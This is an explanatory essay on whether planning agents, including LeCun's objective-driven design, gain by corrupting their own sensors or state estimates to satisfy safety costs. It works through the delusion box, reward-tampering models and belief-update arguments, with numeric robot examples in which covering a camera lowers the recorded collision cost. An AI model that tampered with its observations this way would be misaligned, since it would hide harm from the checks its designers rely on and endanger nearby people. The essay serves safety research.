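# Planning agents' incentives to corrupt their own observations to satisfy safety costs

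## What is a safety cost, and what does a planning agent compute it on?

A planning agent is a machine that predicts the results of several courses of action and follows the one with the lowest predicted cost, a number its designers define. Many robots and self-driving cars work this way. Part of the cost reflects the job, such as the distance left to the destination or the energy spent. Another part, the safety cost, represents harm that the agent should not cause. Designers can add the safety cost to the total as a penalty, or set a limit on it that no plan may exceed.

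The agent has to compute this cost on an internal record of the world, which it builds from sensor readings. Its own actions can change how accurate that record is. For example, a robot that turns its camera to the wall stops detecting the people it might hit. The agent can therefore keep its safety cost low either by avoiding harm or by keeping the harm out of the record. The second is observation tampering, an action that changes how observations or estimates relate to the world, so that the cost function works on false information. The extreme case is a thought experiment called the delusion box, in which an agent can replace its own observations with any it likes. Whether tampering benefits the agent depends heavily on what the cost function receives as its input.

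### The parts of the agent

A delivery robot rolls down an office corridor towards a closed door. Behind the door, a woman is kneeling to tie her shoe, so close that the door would hit her if it swung open.

The *state* is how the world actually is, including the robot's position, the door, the battery's charge and the woman, even though no sensor detects her. The *observation* is the sensors' output at one moment, such as a camera image of a closed door, a distance reading of two metres and a count of wheel turns.

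The *estimator* turns observations into an estimate of the state. A crude estimator uses only the latest image and returns "door closed, nobody about". If the camera recorded the woman walking through the door ten seconds ago, an estimator with a memory can keep her in the estimate after she has left the picture. An estimator can also return a *belief*, a probability distribution over states given everything the agent has observed and done so far. Here that might be a 30% chance that someone is standing or kneeling behind the door and a 70% chance that nobody is.

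In systems that learn from data, the estimator is usually a neural network called an encoder, which outputs a long vector of numbers called the *latent state*. No single number has to represent whether a person is behind the door. That information may be spread over hundreds of numbers or missing altogether, and a designer cannot easily tell which by looking at the vector. A latent state is also not necessarily a belief, since it encodes probabilities only if training happened to make it do so.

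The *world model* takes an estimate and an imagined action and predicts the estimate that would follow. Most of what follows discusses a proposal by Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University. He defined a world model in much the same way in a lecture, and added that anyone who has one can plan with it (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). The *planner* searches for the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost.

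### One planning cycle

The parts run in a loop. The encoder turns the current observation $o$ into a starting estimate, $z_0 = \mathrm{Enc}(o)$. The planner proposes a sequence of actions $a_0, a_1, \dots$, and the world model rolls forward through it one step at a time:

$$z_{t+1} = \mathrm{Pred}(z_t, a_t)$$

The cost function scores every predicted estimate, and the planner adds up the scores:

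$$F = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(z_t)$$

Then the planner searches for a sequence with a lower $F$. If the model and the cost are smooth, it can follow the gradient. Otherwise, it can use tree search. After choosing a sequence, the agent executes only the first action or the first few, takes a new observation and plans again. Control engineers call this model predictive control.

Suppose the designers assign a cost of 100 to hitting a person and 1 to each second of delay. The robot at the door can push straight through, or knock and wait five seconds, by which time anyone behind the door will have moved. If it believes there is a 30% chance that someone is there, pushing through has an expected cost of 30 and knocking has a cost of 5, so it knocks. It would knock at any probability above 5%. If it instead uses the crude estimator, which returns "nobody about", pushing through has a cost of 0 and knocking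 still has a cost of 5, so it pushes through.

The woman's position and the cost function are the same in both cases, and only the input has changed. It changed because the robot's estimator was poor, not because the robot tampered with anything. The example shows that a correct cost function gives no protection against a harm that is missing from the estimate.

Replanning helps to some extent. If the door opens a crack and the camera picks up a shoe, the robot starts its next planning cycle from a better estimate and can stop. But this correction is possible only while the sensors keep supplying data.

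### LeCun's objective-driven design

In the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed an architecture built around this loop. He claims credit for originating almost none of its ideas. He has kept promoting the design, and he now chairs AMI Labs, a startup that is developing it. The paper is useful for studying tampering because LeCun states explicitly where the safety-relevant cost sits in the architecture and what inputs it receives.

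*Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a summary by Meta AI, where he then worked, describes six modules. Perception estimates the current state, and the world model makes predictions. The actor is the planner: it proposes action sequences and searches for the one with the lowest cost. A short-term memory stores estimates, predictions and their costs, and a configurator adjusts all the other modules to the task. The cost module computes a single number that LeCun calls energy and describes as the agent's "discomfort".

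The cost module has two halves that add up:

$$C(z) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(z) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(z)$$

The $IC_i$ are hard-wired terms that make up the *intrinsic cost*. For a robot, LeCun would include terms for excessive force on the body, dangerous heat, low battery and, among the social drives, a term that makes human pain unpleasant to the agent. The $TC_j$ make up the *critic*, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. It trains on records from memory, each containing a time, an estimate and the intrinsic cost at that time. With the critic, the agent doesn't have to simulate far into the future.

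LeCun says the intrinsic cost must be immutable, closed both to learning and to outside modification, because otherwise the agent's behaviour might collapse or drift towards something bad. But the configurator still changes the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ from task to task so that the agent can concentrate on different goals, and a fixed term with a weight near zero has very little effect. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a forum analysis of the paper, identifies the configurator as critical for this reason. It observes that LeCun calls for cost terms to serve as safety guardrails without specifying what they are or how the configurator would learn to adjust them. A designer could close this gap by fixing the weights of the safety terms as well, but the input those terms are computed on is harder to fix.

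LeCun's cost module takes as input either the current state of the world, as produced by the perception module, or possible future states, as predicted by the world model. The paper calls all of these "states", but in the vocabulary above they are estimates, and in a learned system they are latent states. Even the cost term for human pain is computed on the agent's representation of that pain.

LeCun's agent does not rely only on its latest camera image. Besides making predictions, its world model estimates what perception leaves out, using short-term memory to fill in missing information about the present situation and correct inconsistent information. LeCun also suggests keeping the state of the world in a writable memory, in which each event updates only the entries it affects. In his example, when someone carries a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room, only the entries for the bottle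 and the two rooms change. An agent built this way that had seen the woman go through the door would have an entry for her. That entry should remain when she is out of sight, and covering the camera would not delete it, because neither is an event that affects her.

That is a real defence, and any argument about tampering in such systems has to answer it, but its strength depends on modules that LeCun leaves free to learn. Memory cannot hold a person whom no sensor ever registered, and the world model uses its training to estimate whatever is missing. LeCun lists partial sensor information, incomplete representations and inaccurate world models among the agent's sources of uncertainty. The configurator also primes perception to extract what is relevant to the current task, so whether perception picks up a stranger behind a door depends on whether the configurator treats safety as part of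 every task.

The design allows for caution under uncertainty. The world model can generate several possible futures for one plan, and the planner can minimise the average cost or a combination of the average and the variance. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a set of slides for a talk at Harvard, also allows planning for the worst case. A worst-case planner at the door would knock if at least one of the predicted futures contained a person. If none did, it would push through like the crude robot, because the planner considers only the futures that the model generates.

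### Safety by design

The safety terms became more prominent in LeCun's later talks. In the Harvard slides he introduced guardrail objectives, which he defined as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety", and applied them to the entire predicted trajectory. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides of the Brown lecture, keeps that arrangement in its diagram of multi-step planning, which attaches guardrail costs to the predicted states along the way and a task cost to the final one. A robot that knocks somebody over on its way to the right room still ends in the right final state, so only a cost on the intermediate states penalizes the collision. LeCun also extends the scheme to planning at several levels of detail, as in a trip from New York to Paris that breaks down into a taxi ride and a walk to the street, and gives each level its own guardrails.

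In the Harvard slides, LeCun uses this structure to argue for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", unlike large language models. These produce text one piece at a time, and in his view nobody can make them reliably controllable without a major redesign. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good behaviour, makes bad outputs less likely in situations like those in the examples, but gives no guarantee elsewhere. In an objective-driven system, the planner scores each plan against the guardrails before the agent acts, even in situations nobody foresaw during training. LeCun made the boldest version of this claim in a LinkedIn post, which TechSpot quoted in *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*. He wrote that he would hardwire the architecture so that "the only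 actions they can take" are ones that serve the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails.

How much this promises depends on what "subject to" means. LeCun's slides use the language of costs and the language of constraints side by side. If guardrails are penalties, the planner minimises

$$C_{\text{task}}(z_T) + \sum_t G(z_t)$$

and a large enough gain on the task can buy a violation. If they are constraints, the planner minimises $C_{\text{task}}(z_T)$ over only those plans for which $G(z_t)$ stays below a fixed limit at every step, and no gain on the task can buy anything. The claim is strongest in the constraint version. Grant that version, along with a planner that never makes a search error and a function $G$ that captures exactly what the designers mean by harm. (The robot-planning demonstration in the Brown slides tests none of this. It uses DINO-WM, a world model that predicts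 image features, and the only cost in its diagram is the distance to the target.)

Even then, the architecture guarantees only that the agent never starts on a plan whose *predicted estimates* violate the guardrail. Concluding that the agent never causes the harm requires two further premises. The starting estimate $z_0$ must contain the facts on which the harm depends, and the world model must keep those facts in its predictions under every action the planner might consider, including actions that move, block or switch off a sensor. Making $G$ immutable ensures neither premise, because both concern $z$.

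LeCun describes a reactive mode, in which the agent acts without planning. In this mode, an action changes the world, which changes what perception delivers, which in turn changes the cost. His point is that the agent cannot compute gradients through the real world and so benefits from a model of it. But because the cost depends on perception, an action can also affect the cost by interfering with perception itself. The robot can lower its cost by changing where people are in relation to the door, or possibly by changing what its camera delivers about them.

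Immutability protects the cost function but may not protect its inputs. If an available action can make the state estimate diverge from the true state, whether the agent chooses that action depends on what the world model predicts it will do, and on whether the plan containing it gets a lower cost than plans that keep the estimate accurate.

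## How can distorting a sensor lower the cost while the harm goes ahead?

The delusion box is the simplest setting for studying whether tampering with observations benefits an agent. Ring and Orseau (2011) devised it in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* and worked out which agents would use it.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the agent's surroundings into two parts. The inner environment is the world proper, and at each step it produces an observation $o^e_t$. On its way to the agent, this observation passes through the delusion box, a program that can replace it with another:

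$$o_t = d(a_t, o^e_t)$$

Each of the agent's actions has two components, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$, where $d_t$ reprograms the box and $a^e_t$ acts on the inner environment. At the start, the box passes every observation through unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to consider the box's existence likely.

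They modelled the agent on AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and takes the action with the highest expected value. No computer could run it. But it makes the best possible choice given what it maximises, so any odd behaviour comes from its objective and can't be put down to a lack of intelligence. Ring and Orseau compared four versions with different objectives:

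- The *reinforcement-learning agent* receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation and maximises the total. (A reward is a cost with the sign reversed.) It programs the box to set the reward to 1.
- The *goal-seeking agent* scores once, when its observations match a description of the goal, and scores more if this happens sooner. It programs the box to output the shortest series of observations that matches.
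- The *prediction-seeking agent* scores whenever it predicts its next observation correctly. It programs the box to output something predictable.
- The *knowledge-seeking agent* maximises what it learns, by choosing actions whose results rule out as many hypotheses as possible. The box would cut it off from the inner environment, where there is most to learn, so it makes no constant use of it.

The reinforcement-learning agent needs to replace only one number and can still receive accurate information about everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, so they lose accurate information about their environment.

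How sure must the agent be that the box exists before it tries to use it? Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates the argument for the reinforcement-learning agent compactly. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that there is a box, and $r$ the average reward it expects if there is one and it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$, because the agent gets a reward of 1 if the box exists and, at worst, 0 if it doesn't. Not using it is worth at most $rP + (1 - P)$, because the agent gets $r$ if the box exists and, at best, 1 if it doesn't. The box wins once

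$$P > rP + (1 - P), \quad\text{that is,}\quad P > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

The threshold is two thirds when $r = 0.5$ and about 91% when $r = 0.9$, so an agent that does well honestly needs stronger evidence before it switches. But for any $r$ below 1, exploration can raise $P$ above the threshold. The bounds also favour honesty, because they are calculated on the assumption that a world without a box would give the full reward. An agent that expected less from that world would switch earlier.

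For the goal-seeking agent, the threshold can be tiny because it halves for every step that faking the goal saves over reaching it. If faking the goal takes three steps and reaching it takes ten, a probability of 1 in 128 is enough. Hibbard cautions that these arguments are not complete proofs, although Ring and Orseau write them formally.

### A sensor setting that the agent can change

No real robot has a box that returns any observation on request, but most can do something to their sensors. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, model this milder case by writing the observation as

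$$O_t = O(S_t;\, \Theta^O_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state, and the parameter $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the sensor currently relates the features that matter for the task to its readings. A clean lens corresponds to one value of the parameter and a lens with tape over it to another. The agent's reward depends on $O_t$. An action can therefore raise the reward by changing the world, which the sensor then picks up:

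$$A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

It can also raise the reward by changing the sensor, even if nothing else in the world improves:

$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

Everitt and colleagues define tampering as a change to this relationship "beyond its intended range of variation". The qualification is necessary because ordinary behaviour also changes the relationship. For example, a robot that turns its head gets a different picture of the same room, as its designers intended. Extending this definition to the estimator formally defines observation tampering as an action that moves the relationship between the state and the agent's estimate outside the range the designers intended.

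The definition refers to features that matter for the task because an agent can hide those features without changing the sensor's relationship to the full state. Suppose the agent holds a photograph of an empty corridor in front of its camera. The camera still delivers an accurate image of whatever is in front of it, but the image no longer depends on whether there are people in the corridor.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid in which an agent is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area. The agent can see only four squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a certain square adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and the fake stays there as the agent moves. Four fakes fill the view, and a fifth clears it. The agent gets the highest reward by collecting four fakes and then walking to the goal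 area.

Distorting a sensor differs from rewriting the reward function, which Everitt and colleagues treat as a separate problem and which LeCun's immutable cost is meant to prevent. It also differs from exploiting a badly chosen objective. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and that would soon learn to drive in circles. The robot's observations are all accurate, but its designers rewarded the wrong thing.

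### Ways to falsify the record

An agent can cover the sensor, move it, switch it off or drive to a spot where the sun dazzles it. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

An agent can also leave the sensor alone and change what is in front of it. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare this kind of self-delusion to looking for milk in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes. A delivery robot could park a trolley between its camera and the people it is about to pass, so that they don't appear in its images even though the camera works properly.

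Third, a robot could corrupt what happens after the image arrives. It could restart itself to erase its memory of a woman who walked through a door. If its encoder keeps learning from its own recordings, it could stay in empty corridors until the encoder no longer detects people. Even a change that loses no information can do damage. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one version of a model encodes 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1), and another version encodes it as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function that takes these numbers as input would encourage the opposite behaviour after a switch between versions.

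Looking away is the hardest case to classify. A robot that points its camera at the floor whenever it passes a doorway has not damaged the camera or staged a scene, and it may have a legitimate reason to look down. One test is whether its plan would still have had the lowest cost if the camera had kept the doorway in view. A plan in which the robot looks down to avoid a cable would pass. If the plan had the lowest cost only because nobody appeared in the images, the missing view lowered the cost just as tape on the lens would have.

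### The covered camera

Showing that an agent has an incentive to tamper with its sensor requires numbers, not just a causal path from action to sensor to reward. As Everitt and colleagues point out, causal diagrams can show that an incentive is absent but never that it is present.

Suppose a robot has to cross a busy building. Its planner assigns a cost of 1 to each unit of time and 10 to hitting a person. The planner computes the safety cost from predicted camera images, multiplying 10 by the probability that the images will show a collision. The robot can take a detour through an empty wing, take the direct route with a 30% chance of hitting someone, or cover its lens and then take the direct route. Covering the lens takes half a unit of time and raises the chance of a collision to 40%, because the robot can no longer see people and brake for them.

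| Plan | Time | True chance of harm | True total cost | Recorded total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Direct, camera clear | 1 | 0.3 | 4 | 4 |
| Direct, lens covered | 1.5 | 0.4 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

The safety cost makes the robot take the detour when it has no way to cover the lens. If covering the lens is an option, a planner that scores observations will choose it, because a black image contains no collision. That plan has the lowest recorded cost, even though its true cost is the highest.

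Raising the cost of harm doesn't help. If hitting a person costs 100, the direct route with a clear camera rises to 31 and the true cost of the covered route to 41.5. The recorded cost of the covered route is still 1.5, because the recorded collision risk is zero. A strict limit fails in the same way. Forbidding any plan with a recorded collision risk above 5% rules out the direct route with a clear camera but still allows the one with a covered lens.

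The gain from covering the lens also depends on how dangerous the situation is. If there is no detour and the chance of hitting someone on the direct route is $p$, the recorded cost is $1 + 10p$ with a clear camera and 1.5 with a covered lens, so covering the lens lowers the recorded cost only if $p$ is above 5%. In a nearly empty building, the robot would leave the lens uncovered. Engineers testing it there would see no tampering, but the robot would start covering the lens when the corridors filled up.

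The planner in this example only compares the costs of three plans and returns the plan with the lowest cost, so the robot doesn't need a concept of deception.

### Removing evidence is easier than forging it

The agents in the earlier thought experiments have to produce a particular false signal. An agent rewarded for diamonds gains nothing by covering its lens, because a black image contains no diamonds. Everitt and Hutter describe a chess-playing agent that alters its sensors to always report the maximum reward, a result it could not get by switching them off.

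An agent that minimises a safety cost only has to get rid of evidence of harm, which is easier than forging the evidence of success that a reward seeker needs. The covered-camera robot, for example, just needs its camera not to show a collision, so tape, darkness, glare, dirt, a lost video frame or a view of the ceiling would all work.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a reward-maximising agent with an incomplete view of its world will rewire its reward whenever it can. The proof assumes that the rewired reward is higher than any the agent could earn legitimately. This is a substantial assumption for a reward seeker, since clumsy tampering might produce a lower reward. The counterpart for a safety cost is that tampering can make the cost as low as any legitimate behaviour could. This is often true by construction, because the cost can't fall below zero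 and a blank image already brings it to zero.

Blanking a sensor is easier for a planner to discover than forging its readings. A planner that tries random action sequences is far more likely to find one that points the camera at a wall than one that assembles a convincing fake diamond. Blanking also works with a less detailed world model, because it is easy to predict that a covered lens gives a black image. And the agent can blank out evidence gradually. Turning the camera slightly away from a crowd removes a few people from the record, so a planner that improves its plan in small steps lowers the cost at each step, whereas a half-finished forgery may not lower it at all.

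Blinding a sensor gives no advantage if the cost function does not treat missing evidence as evidence of safety. Designers could add a cost for every black image, or require a clear view of an empty corridor before the robot may move. The robot would then have to fake that view, which is harder than blacking out the camera. Most planners also have a task cost that they can lower only with positive evidence. A delivery robot, for example, must show progress towards its destination, which it can't do if all its sensors are dead. The lowest-cost record therefore shows the route accurately but omits the people on it.

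### When the gain exists

For tampering to lower the cost, the agent must have an action that affects how accurate its estimate is. Control engineers call this property the *dual effect* and have studied it since well before the delusion box. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, traces it to Feldbaum, who observed that a controller in an uncertain process must both steer the process and probe it to learn how it behaves. Under Bar-Shalom and Tse's later, more precise definition, control has no dual effect of second order if the agent's past actions do not affect the covariance of its estimation error, which measures how uncertain the agent still is after using all its data.

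Some standard models have no dual effect, meaning that an agent's actions can't change how uncertain its estimate is, so it can't blind itself. This is the case when the dynamics are linear, actions add to the state, and the sensor noise is fixed. Corva shows that a small change to the model is enough to create a dual effect. In his example, an agent on a line has a predicted variance of 2, and its sensor gets noisier with distance from the origin. If the agent stays at the origin, the next observation cuts the variance to about 0.67. If it moves two units away, the variance falls only to about 1.43. Real sensors often behave like this, and Corva mentions cameras, which become nearly useless in the dark.

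Corva addresses agents that value information and so have a reason to go where their sensors work well. A safety cost that falls as observations get worse gives an agent a reason to go where its sensors work badly. The definition of the dual effect assumes an estimator that draws correct statistical conclusions from its data, so it leaves out cases where a crude estimator is confidently wrong, such as when it mistakes a photograph of an empty corridor for the corridor itself.

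It isn't enough that the action would distort the estimate. The world model has to predict that it will, or the planner has no reason to choose it. Everitt and Hutter build this into their definition of a reinforcement-learning agent, which picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\, B(r \mid s)\, r$$

Both $B$ terms are the agent's own probabilities. The chess player tampers if it predicts that an action will lead to a state with altered sensors and that those sensors will then report full reward. If the robot's world model predicted that the camera would still show the corridor through a piece of tape, the robot would expect covering the lens to waste half a unit of time.

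That kind of protection depends on the robot's ignorance, and it tends to weaken as world models improve. Accidents can weaken it too. If a plastic bag blows over the lens, the robot might record an hour without any safety cost. LeCun's critic trains on such records, so it could learn to predict low future costs when the lens is covered.

Finally, the tampering has to change the input to the cost. In the covered-camera example, the cost uses only images. If it also used a force sensor on the bumper, that sensor would register the collision, and taping over the lens would not be enough. If it used an estimate that still placed people in the corridor after the image went black, covering the lens might not lower the cost.

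Even when all these conditions hold, an agent has reason to tamper only if it gains more than it loses by doing so. The robot covers its lens because the false record saves it more than the half unit of time that covering takes.

### The agent needs its sensors too

Losing accurate observations usually makes an agent worse at its task, which discourages tampering. Everitt and colleagues describe a second causal path from observation to reward, in which the agent uses the observation to choose its next action, and that action affects later rewards. An agent whose reward function uses the same observations it does therefore has a reason to keep them informative.

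In the covered-camera example, the robot lost only the time it took to cover the lens. Suppose it also needs the camera to find its way, and that driving blind takes $x$ more units of time. The covered route then has a recorded cost of $1.5 + x$, so the detour has the lower recorded cost if $x$ is greater than 1.5. If the robot would get hopelessly lost without its camera, covering the lens is a worse plan than the detour, even when the cost is calculated from the false record.

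This restraint weakens if the safety cost has its own sensor. Everitt and colleagues note that when the agent and the reward function use different observations, the disincentive disappears and the net incentive to tamper grows. If the robot navigates with a laser scanner and uses the camera only to compute its safety cost, then $x$ is zero. Engineers have good reasons to separate the two sensors, because a fault in the navigation sensor then can't disable the safety check. But the separation also lets the robot disable the safety check without losing information it needs to navigate.

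In a second version of Ring and Orseau's thought experiment, the environment can read and overwrite the agent's program. In one special case, the reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward and still receive everything the inner environment sends. It sets its reward to 1 and then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its program intact. It still watches the world closely, but only for threats. The goal-seeking agent faces a conflict, because faking the goal generally means overwriting observations that might warn it of danger. Ring and Orseau expect it either to find a safe place first and use the box there, or to pursue the goal without faking it.

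A shared sensor offers less protection if the agent can choose when to tamper. The robot could navigate with a clear lens, cover it for the few seconds it takes to pass a crowded doorway, and then uncover it. It would lose almost no useful information, but the sensor would not record the moments the safety cost was meant to measure.

### Do trained agents pursue low cost at all?

The argument so far assumes that the agent chooses actions because they score well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same assumption about capable agents that learn from rewards. It argues that because training maximises the sum of expected future rewards, the optimal policy is to seize control of the reward signal and keep people from undoing this.

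Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that we can't infer what a trained agent pursues from what its training rewarded. In his account, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets a reward each time it puts trash in a can, training strengthens its routines for recognising and picking up trash. The robot may later learn that pressing a button also produces rewards. But its training hasn't made it choose actions for the sake of reward, so it has no particular reason to press the button. It even has a reason not to, since pressing would train it to press more and collect less trash. Turner doesn't think the matter is settled by proofs that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward, because they require more exploration than a real agent could survive.

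Turner grants that AIXI, the model for Ring and Orseau's agents, explicitly maximises reward, but he doubts that real systems trained with rewards come to resemble it. This is a serious objection to drawing conclusions about trained networks from the delusion box. In a note added in 2023, he specified that his essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a network's behaviour directly after each reward, without using a world model to compare plans.

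An agent of the kind LeCun proposes chooses among plans by comparing their predicted costs, whether or not the cost was also used as a training signal. The robot can therefore choose to cover its lens without having been rewarded for it or having tried it before, if its search includes that plan and its world model predicts a low cost.

In a forum debate titled *when is reward ever the optimization target*, several contributors accept some version of this distinction. One gives the example of a program that generates several answers and returns the one a reward model scores highest, which is plainly a search for reward. Another argues that the distinction is less firm than it looks, because model-free training can produce an agent that does pursue reward. He describes a task with two options, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network learns to pick that option and keeps picking it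 after the reward moves to the other. A network with memory, trained by the same method but with its past rewards as an input, tries the old option a few times and then switches, even though its training has ended.

Turner's argument still partly applies to a planner's learned parts. A critic trained only on records from a clear lens could predict any cost for a covered one, including a high cost. A planner that searches only a few seconds ahead will also miss tampering that takes an hour to prepare. But covering a lens takes a moment and lowers the cost within the same plan, so even a short search could find it.

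## Does the gain vanish if the cost is computed on the modelled world?

The covered-camera robot profits from a black image because its planner computes the safety cost from images. Hibbard proposed in 2012 to compute it on something else. His agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed, and then calculates utility on the states of that model. (Utility, like reward, is a score to maximise.)

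He got the idea from his dogs. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he was confident they were in the kitchen, and he used a mental model to judge that they were reasonably happy. A film on television gives him false observations, but he knows that films are make-believe and doesn't use them to update his picture of the real world.

### Hibbard's two steps

Let $h$ be the agent's history of actions and observations. In the first step, the agent picks the most probable program that could have produced it:

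$$q_0 = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

The prior $\rho(q)$ favours short programs. In the second step, the agent averages a utility over the histories $z$ of internal states that this program may have gone through:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

When the designers define $u_{q_0}$ on the model's states, observations affect the result mainly as evidence about $z$.

Hibbard demonstrates this with two small worlds. One has a single variable that matters, which we can picture as a lamp. The lamp is set randomly to on or off every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. At each step, the agent predicts the lamp's next state and scores 1 if it is right. The agent also has a delusion box, which lets it replace its observation of the lamp with any other it chooses.

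During a training phase, the agent overrides its view for a step or two, then stops and finds that the view returns to its previous value. Something other than the view must have stored that value, so the agent's model needs a separate variable for the lamp. The designers' specification, "the environment variable that is observed", then refers to the lamp rather than the agent's view of it.

An agent with a clear view predicts three steps out of four with certainty and guesses the fourth, so its average score is 0.875. An agent that always overrides its view can only guess, so it averages 0.5. It could show itself a lamp that matches every bet, but those false observations would add nothing to its score.

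Hibbard's general reason is that such an agent scores higher when its probabilities are sharper, and it has to keep observing to sharpen them. He makes an exception for deterministic worlds, where an agent that has learned an accurate model has no further use for observations. A weaker version of this exception holds for the lamp. An agent that looks at every fourth step and overrides its view during the other three still averages 0.875, so faking those views neither raises nor lowers its score.

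The approach also requires more work from the designers. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out that engineers who write a car's environment model themselves can naturally define the car's goal in terms of that model. If the agent learns its model, the designers have to describe what they care about before the model exists and rely on a procedure to find it in the model later. One of his examples is a utility of 1 when "John Smith is healthy". If the description matches nothing in the learned model, or several things, the agent fails or keeps searching.

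Hibbard acknowledged that he argued from examples and had no proof for a broad class of agents. A more general argument follows from how beliefs change with new evidence.

### Why a foreseen distortion gains nothing

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, describe an agent that never sees the state and keeps a belief $b$ about it. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, the agent calculates a new belief:

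$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\,\sum_s T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

$T$ is the probability that the action turns state $s$ into $s'$, so the sum is the agent's prediction of the new state before it observes $o$. $O$ is the probability of observing $o$ in the new state after that action. Multiplying by $O$ raises the probability of states in which $o$ is likely and lowers that of the others.

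If the robot has covered its lens, it gets a black image in every possible state, so $O$ is 1 for all of them and drops out of the formula. The new belief then equals the prediction. If the robot predicted a 40% chance of a collision before it set off with the lens covered, it still believes 40% after seeing the black image. Covering the lens with a photograph of an empty corridor doesn't change the belief either, because the robot knows it would see the same photograph whatever happened.

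Suppose the robot instead turns its camera partly aside, so that it captures only half of all collisions, and the chance of a collision is again 40%. With probability 0.2 the robot sees a collision, and its believed risk rises to 1. With probability 0.8 it sees none, and its believed risk falls only to $0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25$, because it knows the camera misses half of all collisions. The average believed risk is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.4$, the same as before.

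This holds for any way of distorting the images. Let $H(s)$ be the cost of the harm in state $s$, and let the safety cost be its average over the belief, $C(b) = \sum_s b(s)\,H(s)$. Kaelbling and colleagues build their reward in this way and remark that it looks strange, since the agent seems to be "rewarded for merely believing" that things are good. But now average the future cost over everything the agent might observe:

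$$\mathbb{E}\left[C(b')\right] = \sum_o \Pr(o \mid a) \sum_s \Pr(s \mid o, a)\, H(s) = \sum_s \Pr(s \mid a)\, H(s)$$

The right-hand side is the expected harm, which contains no observations. This is the law of total expectation. The forum entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the everyday version, which is that merely expecting to see some evidence should not shift a belief. An agent may get lucky and see a clear image after a risky drive, but it cannot expect in advance that its observations will, on average, lower its estimate of the harm.

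In the covered-camera example, the covered route therefore still has an expected harm of $10 \times 0.4 = 4$ and a true total of 5.5, so the robot takes the detour.

The equality requires the cost to be an average over the belief. A limit on believed risk is not an average, so an agent under such a limit can benefit from ignorance even when all its beliefs are correct. If the agent uses the same model, which supplies $T$ and $O$, both to predict its observations and to interpret them, the equality holds *within that model*, even if the model is wrong. This consistency is enough to remove the gain from a distortion the agent foresees. The believed cost matches the true cost only if the model is also correct, and Kaelbling and colleagues assume that it is.

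The equality holds for a fixed course of action. An agent that can change its plan after looking can lower its expected cost. The robot in the earlier example knocks, at a cost of 5, because it believes there is a 30% chance that someone is behind the door. If the door had a glass pane, the robot could look first and knock only when it saw somebody, which would reduce the average cost to 1.5. Looking is therefore worth up to 3.5 to the robot. Kaelbling and colleagues find more generally that an agent tends to do worse in the long run when it is very uncertain, because it cannot fit its actions to the situation. So an agent of this kind usually has a reason to keep its lens clean, though it will skip a look that costs more than the information is worth.

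### Whose estimate does the planner score?

So far the robot has predicted harm with everything it knows at planning time, including that it is about to cover its lens. Many planners could work differently and score what their estimator *will report* once the images have arrived. The two scores for a plan $a$ are

$$F_{\text{now}}(a) = \text{time}(a) + 10\,\Pr(\text{harm} \mid a)$$

$$F_{\text{later}}(a) = \text{time}(a) + 10\sum_o \Pr(o \mid a)\,\hat h(o)$$

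where $\hat h(o)$ is the probability of harm that the estimator will return when it receives observation $o$. If the estimator updates correctly, the scores agree. If it reads a black image as an empty corridor, then $\hat h(\text{black}) = 0$ and the old gain is back.

| Plan | Harm predicted now | Future estimator, correct update | Future estimator, black read as empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 3 | 3 | 3 |
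| Direct, camera clear | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Direct, lens covered | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

In the last column, the planner may have a perfect model of the world. It can predict a 40% chance of a collision and that the estimator will miss it, and still return the covered route, because the objective contains only the estimator's output. The result is the same if that output is called a "state" or a "belief". A better world model doesn't help, since it only lets the planner predict the estimator's mistake more reliably.

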